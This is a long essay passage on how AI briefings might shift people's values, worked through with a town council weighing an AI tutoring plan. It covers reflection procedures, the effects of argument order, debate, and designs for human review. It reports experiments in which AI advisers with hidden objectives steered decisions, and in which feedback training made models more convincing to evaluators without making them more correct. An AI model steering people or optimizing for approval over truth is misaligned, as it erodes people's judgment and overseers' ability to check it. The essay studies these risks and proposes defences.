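The method can also reject the right answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine that most mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, so a sane person breathing ordinary air would be the outlier. To address this, the researchers would give extra weight to conditions like those people are adapted to. They call the whole method their current best guess and say it needs much more work, partly because the AI would have to predict what other people might have done differently.

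The protection therefore depends heavily on choices people make outside the system. A contributor to the discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK* wants AI to give people the time, space and safety to work out what they value. People should decide when and how AI joins in that process, without being forced by competitive pressure.

### The order of the arguments

Even with good protection, the result may depend on what people hear first. Suppose the former teacher will hear two true accounts. One describes lonely children in ordinary classrooms and, taken alone, supports rating the loss of the classroom at 0. The other describes adults who are grateful that school made them get along with people unlike themselves, and supports a rating of −10. Each account moves her rating halfway from its current value to the value that account supports. The gain in learning is still worth +5 to her.

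| Order | After the first account | After the second account | Her total for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely children, then grateful adults | −4 | −7 | −2, so she opposes it |
| Grateful adults, then lonely children | −9 | −4.5 | +0.5, so she supports it |

If she keeps hearing the accounts in alternation, her rating ends up swinging between about −3.3 and −6.7, and she sides with whichever account she heard last.

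A more careful reasoner might average her starting rating with the two accounts. That gives −6 in either order, so she opposes the plan. But if she gives her starting rating no weight, the average is −5 and she is undecided. Her verdict therefore depends on which rule she uses, and the facts about schools don't determine which rule is ideal.

One commenter on Armstrong's *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013) objected that no human brain can hold all the facts, so the AI must choose which to present and in what order. Even "full information" therefore involves selection when the recipient is human. A commenter on another of his essays, *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, suggested asking the questions in every possible way and looking for answers that agree. Ten arguments can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but a random sample of a few hundred orders would show whether most lead to the same verdict.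 If the verdicts split evenly, the council would at least know that the AI's choice of order could decide the vote.

Armstrong doubted that this would settle much, because people's values contradict one another, especially their values about how to resolve contradictions.

### Where reflection stops

In many accounts of ideal reflection, the process ends when the person no longer wants to change. Armstrong objects in *Values determined by “stopping” properties* that this condition depends only on the end state, not on where the person started or how she got there. People in a drugged stupor who don't want to wake up satisfy it, and so do the blissful meditators in the story of the superintelligent messiah.

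A game adapted from his essay shows how far a series of sensible steps can lead. Two players both start at the number 100. Each receives the lower of their two numbers in euros, and a player who alone has the lower number gets 2 euros extra. They take turns changing their numbers until neither wants to. The first player drops to 99 and would get 101 euros instead of 100. The second drops to 98 for the same reason. They continue until one is at 0 and the other at 1. The player at 0 receives 2 euros and the other receives nothing. If they had started at 1,000, they would have ended in the same place.

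Armstrong suggests penalizing reflection for moving too far from its starting point. This requires a measure of distance, and a reader pointed out that people don't mind if some of their values drift. One measure proposed in the discussion is how much someone would lose, by her own standards, if an optimizer for different values replaced one for hers. By the former teacher's original values, ordinary schools are worth 0 and the tutoring plan is worth −3. An AI serving her new values would choose the plan, so the distance is 3 points.

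Armstrong also suggests preventing the AI from steering how people's values change, but admits that their values would then just drift at random. He is less confident in restricting the AI to gentle methods such as relaxed conversation, and in *New circumstances, new values?* (2017) he asks what happens when a pleasant ten-minute conversation amounts to brainwashing.

Carlsmith has trouble finding a stopping point that isn't arbitrary. If ten copies of you think for a thousand years while another ten check every step, you could still ask for a hundred copies, a million years, or another layer of checking. He compares this to a contest to name the largest number. The conclusions may stop changing long before then, so that extra checking makes no difference, but a stable conclusion isn't necessarily a good one, as the people in the stupor show.

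### When reflection goes wrong

*Mahatma Armstrong* describes a mildly altruistic person who improves himself in a series of apparently reasonable steps and ends up destroying all life. Yudkowsky replied that he would show the AI this story as an example of what not to do. He then imagined the AI asking him to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. In another reader's continuation of the joke, the human admits he isn't clever enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter, and the AI asks for a general rule about which upgrades are safe.

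One proposed remedy was to let the original person reject the final result. A reader objected that a committed racist would then stay racist, and suggested a compromise that allows only two or three steps beyond what the person accepts now. Another proposal was to have the first and last versions of the person argue and see whether the first is convinced. But someone asked whether persuasion by hypnosis would count, since the last version might consider hypnosis an ethical way to save time.

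Horror at the result doesn't prove failure either. One reader compared the story to children who foresee that they will care more about work and less about play as adults, and who try to solve the "problem" of growing up.

Carlsmith gives a case in which the procedure can't be neutral. A novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors, but it regularly turns altruists into egoists. Whether an altruist's idealized preferences are selfish then depends on whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel, so whoever makes that choice largely decides the result.

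### People who reach different answers

Two council members could reflect equally well and still disagree, with one caring most about children's freedom and the other about children's ability to live with people they didn't choose. Yudkowsky proposes leaving options open where people's wishes don't cohere. This is hard for a council that runs schools, because delaying the decision also affects how current students grow up.

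Agreement could also mean either that people have discovered something true or that the idealization process pushes everyone in the same direction. In the comments under *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong argued that if ten trillion moral starting points all led to one of a thousand endpoints, the process would determine the outcome more than people's values would. A reader didn't see this as a flaw, since most methods of finding the best answer have far fewer endpoints than starting points.

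Some people think it is safe to bet that all good methods of reflection reach the same conclusions. If they do, you gain by following them, and if they don't, there was no correct answer and you lose nothing. In a reply to Carlsmith, a reader objected that this works only for people whose values are still unsettled. The former teacher had firm views about the classroom, so she could lose something she cared about by deferring to a method that might have reached any conclusion.

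Partial agreement can still be useful. Carlsmith notes that almost none of the people he might become on reflection would devote themselves to eating bricks, however much they disagreed about other things. If every reasonable way of deliberating led the council to reject a plan, the council would have a strong reason to drop that plan, even if different ways of deliberating led to different alternatives.

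### When the AI reports the ideal judgment

Nobody can carry out ideal reflection, so someone has to predict its result, and a capable AI may be the best predictor available. Suppose the AI tells the council that eight of its nine members would support the tutoring plan after ten years of reflection. The members ask why, and the AI gives an honest explanation that convinces them.

The council members can check that explanation only with judgment that the AI's briefings have already influenced. In Christiano's model, the council wants to know X but still observes only X′. Suppose half of such predictions are correct, and the members accept the explanation for 90% of the correct ones and 80% of the incorrect ones. A prediction whose explanation they accept then has about a 53% chance of being correct, only slightly higher than the original 50%.

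The prediction can even make their control weaker than it was before. If a member still objects, the AI may tell her that she would drop the objection on reflection. She can't refute that by disagreeing, because her disagreement now is consistent with the prediction. After an ordinary briefing, her objection would still stand. Under Yudkowsky's rule about Fred, it would stand here too.

Asking which kind of reflection the members would choose doesn't solve the problem, because they may currently disagree or have no view. Asking what they would choose after ideal reflection requires someone to have already decided what counts as ideal. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select. It also isn't enough for the reflected self to approve of how it got there, since brainwashed people also approve of the process that changed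 them.

### Checks that survive

Overseers can still test the procedure without knowing the ideal answer by asking the AI for predictions that can soon be checked. Before a six-week break, the AI could predict how each of the nine members will answer ten questions after discussing them with colleagues and outside experts, but not with the AI. The clerk would seal the predictions so that they can't influence anyone. If 70 of the 90 answers don't change, always predicting "no change" would get 70 right, so the AI has to do clearly better than that. Success over six weeks would be weak evidence that the AI can predict the results of ten years of reflection, but failure would be a good reason to ignore its longer-term predictions.

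They can also try using the procedure to reach the opposite conclusion. Carlsmith, drawing on a discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman, suggests that a method of persuasion is less legitimate if it would have worked for any message. The council could have the AI guide one group of residents towards the tutoring plan and a similar group towards ordinary schools. If 80% of each group endorsed whatever the AI had argued for, "endorsed after reflection" would mean almost nothing.

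This check can flag harmless influences and miss misleading ones. Most people become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that manipulation. Some misleading arguments work for only one conclusion, so a one-sided result doesn't prove that the method tracks anything worth following.

Repeating the procedure with the arguments in a different order, different briefing writers, and participants with different starting views would show which of these determine the result. It would not reveal a mistake common to every version of the procedure.

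### Reflective equilibrium

People can only test their values against other values they hold, so all moral reflection may seem as circular as the council's. The philosopher John Rawls called its goal reflective equilibrium. People reach it by comparing their general principles with their judgments about particular cases and revising either when they conflict, until they fit together.

The former teacher might believe that children should choose their own pursuits, and also that a shy boy shouldn't be free to avoid all company. She can qualify the principle or change her mind about the boy. Neither belief automatically takes priority, and each can be a reason to keep or revise the other.

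The philosopher Susan Haack compared how beliefs support one another to a crossword. Each answer has to fit the ones that cross it, which is circular in a sense, but it also has to fit a clue that the solver didn't write. This kind of circularity is fairly harmless as long as the clues come from elsewhere and the solver can erase any answer.

When an AI supplies the principles, the cases and the order in which people consider them, the teacher's beliefs may fit together well because the AI chose them to fit. The danger comes from the AI's control over what people consider, and reflective equilibrium by itself offers no defence against that.

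She can reduce that control by writing down, before the briefing, the cases she feels surest about, including some that count against her own view. Afterwards she can set aside every case and argument that came from the AI and see whether her new view still fits the rest. If it does, she has some support for it that the AI didn't choose. If it doesn't, the AI may have misled her or shown her something important she had never come across, and she would have to look into the AI's cases herself to find out which.

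She can also reject the method. Carlsmith points out that if a way of reflecting would make you give up something you cherish, you can count that as a reason not to reflect that way. He ends up treating his idealized selves as advisers whose authority depends on how much he chooses to defer to them. On that view, the AI's prediction of the ideal judgment is expert testimony, and the members still have to decide how much weight to give it, using values that the briefing may have changed.

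## Training the explainer and arranging the human review

Designers can guard against manipulation without first settling what it is. They can change what the explainer's training rewards and arrange the human review so that a shift in values shows up before the council commits to anything.

### Training on approval

Suppose an AI briefs a council in two styles. Its plain briefings win approval 60% of the time, and those that open with a story about a curious child win it 66% of the time. If training makes each style more common in proportion to the approval it earns, every round multiplies the odds that a briefing opens with a story by 66 ÷ 60, or 1.1. If 1% of briefings open with a story at first, 54% do after 50 rounds and 99% after 100. This can happen even if every story is true and nobody intends to mislead the council.

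Real training is messier, but experiments from 2024, including Carroll's with thumbs-up ratings, found a similar tendency. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human feedback, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The models became better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. After the training, evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long stories and 18 points on programming problems.

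A newer experiment shows how much the quality of the signal depends on the subject. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people rate the options in a decision before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, which multiplied the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight.

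Most people still called those advisers helpful. For emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend, 86.5% rated one steering adviser helpful and 87.2% rated the neutral one helpful, a gap that could easily be chance. If training rewarded "helpful" ratings in the way described above, it would take about 86 rounds to halve the odds of steering. For purchases, such as a fitness tracker, the figures were 86.8% and 97.5%, and halving the odds would take six rounds. Ratings can therefore discourage some bad advice. A question about what childhood is for looks more like the emotional decisions, since the council has no specifications to compare.

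### Rewarding understanding

Developers could reward the AI for what its listeners understand afterwards and ignore how they vote. An examiner who doesn't work with the AI would set the test. The examiner could ask members for the best case against the plan, and could also give them a copy of the plan with a serious error and see who finds it.

Explanations can help people with this kind of checking. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw only an AI's answers corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while people who also read AI-written reasons corrected 47.5%. Overall accuracy was 72.5% with the reasons and 48.5% without them. The figures imply that the AI was right 60% of the time, so people who read its reasons did better than if they had accepted every answer.

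On another task in the same research, people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained itself and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). A revised analysis found that the differences between the four kinds of support just missed statistical significance (p = .055). SmarterArticles concludes that explanations help when readers can check them. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* adds that people are more likely to engage with an explanation if it is simpler than the task. A test with a planted error rewards explanations of that kind, because it measures whether the listener can check the plan.

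The reward still depends on a state of mind, and whoever writes the exam decides which one. If nine questions are about curiosity and one is about classmates, training will favour briefings that dwell on curiosity, and the former teacher's values may shift as they did before. The examiner can reduce this effect by writing the questions after the briefing and taking half of them from opponents of the plan.

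### An explainer with no stake in the conclusion

Another design gives the AI no preference about what its listeners end up wanting. The AI supplies relevant information but doesn't choose it for its effect on their desires.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes grants that this fits most people's idea of honest advice. He rejects it because he thinks the most important use of very capable AI will be to discover important truths and explain them to people. An explainer unconcerned with what its listeners end up believing has no reason to notice their confusion or look for a clearer example. He would rather have something like "a disagreeable nerd" who spots the confusion and works out how to clear it up. Such an explainer nominally optimizes only the listener's beliefs, but beliefs and desires are entangled, so it also affects what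 the listener wants.

His objection is strongest where the AI has to teach something new and unintuitive. It matters much less when a member wants the trial data or the number of pupils who left a pilot school. The council could use an indifferent system for such requests and save the motivated AI teacher for technical matters that members can't otherwise follow. It would then know which parts of the briefing came from a system with a reason to change someone's mind. This division doesn't work for the former teacher, who can't learn what school is like for a lonely child unless someone chooses how to describe it.

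### Competing explainers

In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. Training still rewards each AI for persuading the judge, but each can also gain by pointing out what the other left out. If one AI shows the council only the most persuasive of ten true explanations, its rival can present the other nine.

Debate has helped human judges with factual questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Weaker AI judges didn't improve, which matters to developers who want to use a cheap model as the judge during training. Accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this result doesn't support the paper's description of the benefit as carrying over. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*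 (2025) found that debate made people more accurate about disputed COVID-19 claims than a single AI adviser did, especially people who already held mainstream beliefs.

How well debate seems to work depends on what it is compared with. In many debate experiments, the single adviser, or consultant, argues for the wrong answer half the time, so believing it is a poor strategy. A real AI may be right far more often, which would make it hard to do better than simply accepting its answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in *Confirmation Bias* that they know of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method beat a frontier model that argues for its own answer. In their preliminary experiment, an AI alone got 75% of the questions right. People who chatted with it got 69%, and people who also read an argument for each answer got 73%.

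The balance may also change as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which debate worked better than the other oversight methods tested, but every method worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

The questions in these experiments all had right answers. A debater can win a factual argument by showing that a claim is false, but two accounts of childhood can both be accurate, and then the more eloquently argued one may win. The experiments don't directly support using debate to settle values. Debate could still help the former teacher, who needed someone to remind her of what the briefing had left out.

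The council can test whether eloquence is deciding the outcome by holding the debate before two groups of residents and having the AIs swap sides for the second group. If the same AI wins both times, the residents are responding to skill. If the same side wins both times, its case is probably stronger, unless both AIs overlook the same thing.

### When explanations increase deference

Giving people an AI's reasons doesn't guarantee that they will scrutinize its recommendations. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 innovation proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, people with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially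 when it was to reject. Both AI groups made better decisions than people working alone. Adding written reasons made people follow the recommendations more often but didn't improve their decisions further.

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that a later version of the research found that the written reasons "suppress productive overrides", meaning cases where a person rightly rejects a mistaken recommendation. As a result, people rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. An earlier draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), gave a more hopeful interpretation of some of the evidence. Mouse-tracking data suggested that people who looked more closely at certain rejections overrode more of them, particularly when they could see the reasons. The rise in compliance is therefore better established than any explanation of what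 people were doing while they read.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye-tracking and found that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge. People accepted no more of the advice than before, but they seem to have read the explanation instead of checking the plan.

Recchia and colleagues tested whether independent research corrects this. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on surgery, two areas of law and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave a first estimate, saw GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI. The AI was right 75% of the time and participants' final accuracy was 74%, so they did no better than if they had accepted every answer. A second group, which also got the AI's suggestions on what to look into, scored 73%.

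After doing the research, people were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. One participant followed every suggested line of research, found nothing that disputed the AI, and concluded that it must be correct. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A council member who looks up the briefing's claims could easily make the same mistake as that participant, confirming one true statement after another and growing surer of a conclusion that depends on what the briefing omitted.

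The closest experiment to the council's situation involved experts, honest arguments and choices with no right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a farm advice programme with the help of an AI agent. For each of four choices, such as how to measure productivity, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains that such choices depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them.

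The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Which way the agent leaned on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be chance. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The farms were also fictional, so the analysts may have cared less about them than a council would about its own schools. Even so, interviewing the council members after the vote would be a poor way to find out how much the AI had influenced them.

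### Criteria before the briefing

The council's review should therefore begin before the AI presents anything. Each member writes down what a good plan must achieve, how much each outcome matters and what evidence would change their mind. The former teacher might write that children should spend at least ten hours a week with classmates they didn't pick. She may revise this later, but the clerk keeps both versions and asks her why she changed it.

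*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion can reduce overreliance. But people who think first can still be swayed. In the farm experiment, analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. The written criteria are mainly useful as a record, because without them the teacher may sincerely believe she always thought five hours were enough.

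*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that such procedures tend to take longer and that people like them less. Members will also write some criteria without knowing enough, so they need permission to revise them.

One sign that this step has failed is criteria as vague as "children should flourish". Another is that members revise their criteria in the same direction. If each revision were equally likely to favour or oppose the plan, all six would favour it only one time in 64. Good teaching could still be the cause, but the council would know which criterion to discuss.

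### Reviewers who never hear the briefing

Three of the nine members could agree not to hear the AI's briefing, so that it couldn't shift their judgment. They would read the plan itself, look at the trial results and question human staff, and then record their verdict before talking to the other six.

They will probably make more mistakes, though. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the farm experiment, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. Working without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. The council should put members with relevant experience in both groups, since expertise also helps people resist bad advice. In skin cancer research described in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), non-experts deferred to an AI even when it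 was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors.

Three people are also too few for firm conclusions. Suppose five of the six members who heard the briefing approve of the plan, but only one of the other three does. If the briefing had no effect and six of the nine were going to approve anyway, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided in that direction 23% of the time. The council should use the split to ask what the two groups saw differently, and rely on the larger test on residents to measure the briefing's effect.

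The separation may fail without anyone noticing, because colleagues talk to each other. The farm experiment suggests that the clerk can check for this by comparing the three members' written reasons with the briefing, since people who have absorbed an AI's arguments tend to repeat them. If the briefing's more distinctive phrases appear in a member's reasons, that member has been exposed to it.

### Explanations from separate sources

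The six members who hear the AI should also hear from people and systems with no part in its briefing. For the tutoring plan, these might include the researchers who ran the trials, a teachers' union, and another company's AI, instructed to oppose the plan. *Contrastive Explanations* cites experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice when they got a second opinion, or an explanation of both why a claim might be true and why it might be false.

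This protects the council from one source's omissions only if the sources are separate. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* describes MIT research in which AI advice made people less accurate when they didn't realize it repeated something they already knew. Suppose a member is 50% sure the plan is good, then hears evidence that is three times as likely if the plan is good as if it is bad. The member should now be 75% sure. A second briefing with independent evidence of the same strength would justify 90%. If the second briefing repeats the first one's evidence, the member should stay at 75%, but may not notice the repetition.

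Members should also hear from at least one other source before the AI, because the freelancers who researched each question after seeing the AI's answer tended to confirm it. Nor should members let the AI suggest what to look up.

More sources mean more work, and giving a weak case equal time can earn it undeserved respect. To check whether the sources are independent, the clerk can ask each one what the others left out. If none of them has anything to add, they have either covered the subject completely or drawn on the same material, and the documents they cite will usually show which.

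### Waiting before the vote

Delaying the decision protects it from whichever argument members heard last. If the 25-point advantage of the AI's briefing over the independent one faded as quickly as opinion shifts did in the large British persuasion experiments, only 9 to 11 points would remain after a month.

The delay also gives members time to admit that they can't judge yet, which AI advice seems to discourage. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) describes experiments in which people could answer "I don't know". With AI advice, the share who did so fell from 44% to 3%, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. According to PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, the five experiments had 3,132 participants and used hard questions about small visual details in films, which the AI regularly got wrong. The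 council's ballot should therefore offer "not yet" alongside yes and no.

If the plan is good, waiting means another year of pupils misses out. Members also forget sound evidence along with the rhetoric, so a later judgment isn't necessarily better. A short factual summary from the clerk before the final vote would help.

The council can take a provisional vote after the briefings and another a month later. If approval falls sharply, the first vote partly reflected a temporary effect of the briefings. If approval rises without new evidence, members may have spent the month discussing the plan with the AI or with lobbyists, and the clerk should ask them whether they did.

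### Steps the council can undo

The last protection is to limit the harm a mistaken endorsement can do. The council could open a few tutoring schools for five years and keep the other schools as they are, instead of approving fifty years of tutoring.

Suppose a good plan is worth +10 and a bad one −10, and approval is such weak evidence that the plan has a 51% chance of being good. Approving it outright is worth 5.1 − 4.9 = 0.2. A pilot is right 80% of the time, and the full plan goes ahead only if the results are favourable. After subtracting 1 for delay and expense, the pilot is worth (0.51 × 0.8 × 10) − (0.49 × 0.2 × 10) − 1 = 2.1.

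If the pilot is right only 60% of the time, its value falls to 0.1 and the council would do slightly better without it. A five-year pilot could well be that uninformative about how children turn out at forty, so it has to measure early signs of whatever the members care about, including how pupils treat classmates they dislike, as well as reading scores.

Families who have got used to the tutors may defend them for that reason alone, so the council should assess the results by the criteria it wrote down before the briefing.

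A step can become irreversible without anyone deciding that it should, as teachers retire and the town sells empty buildings. The council can set a minimum in advance, such as enough teachers and classrooms to take every pupil back within a year. Once the town falls below that minimum, the pilot has become a commitment.

### Postponing the deepest questions

Christiano would extend this caution from single plans to moral questions in general. He would like to separate deliberation, in which people work out what they want and settle their disagreements, from competition for money, votes or military power, because competition pushes people to adopt whichever ideologies spread best and to delegate to whichever AI is available first.

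A general pause in competition would do that, but it would be very hard to arrange. His alternative is for AI systems to compete on people's behalf, gathering resources useful for almost any goal, while the people think at their own pace about what to use them for. They can keep making moral progress in the meantime. He suggests they could tell their AIs not to treat untrusted material as evidence about what is good, and rely on material they have chosen carefully.

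This proposal has an advantage over the other ways of dealing with circular approval because nobody has to know yet which changes of values are legitimate, as long as people remain able to work this out later.

Competition may be an obstacle because it can make the deepest questions hard to postpone. AIs that compete on their owners' behalf have to know which resources are worth acquiring, and that can depend on what the owners value. Groups that expect to lose a slow, fair discussion also have a strong reason to win people over now. Christiano fears that people who keep arguing anyway may tell their AIs not to shield them from manipulation.

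A critic thought that very powerful persuasion could block deliberation altogether, because people would no longer trust one another's arguments. Small groups whose members trust one another could still make progress, but they couldn't pass on what they learned. Christiano accepted that people who talk to each other while deliberating have another opportunity to compete.

Another worry is that competition weeds out groups that go badly wrong, and without it a community could reason its way into disastrous values and stay there. Christiano replied that he saw little evidence that such permanent backsliding would be widespread among people with secure property and a good quality of life. But nobody has observed a society under the conditions he has in mind, so there is little evidence against widespread backsliding either.

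People's values can also shift while they wait. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 had the potential for severe disempowerment, where the AI's influence fundamentally compromises a user's own judgment. At those rates, someone who has five conversations a day for ten years, or about 18,000 in total, would average between two and 18 with that potential, though the risk is probably concentrated in far fewer people. Postponement therefore needs the same protections as a single review, for much longer.

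The council can follow Christiano's advice only in part. It can put off deciding whether tutors should eventually teach every child, but this year's pupils still need schooling, and any schooling gives them some idea of what childhood is for. If the council keeps most schools open and runs a small tutoring pilot, it still influences those pupils, but the next council will have teachers who can run either system and adults who grew up with each.
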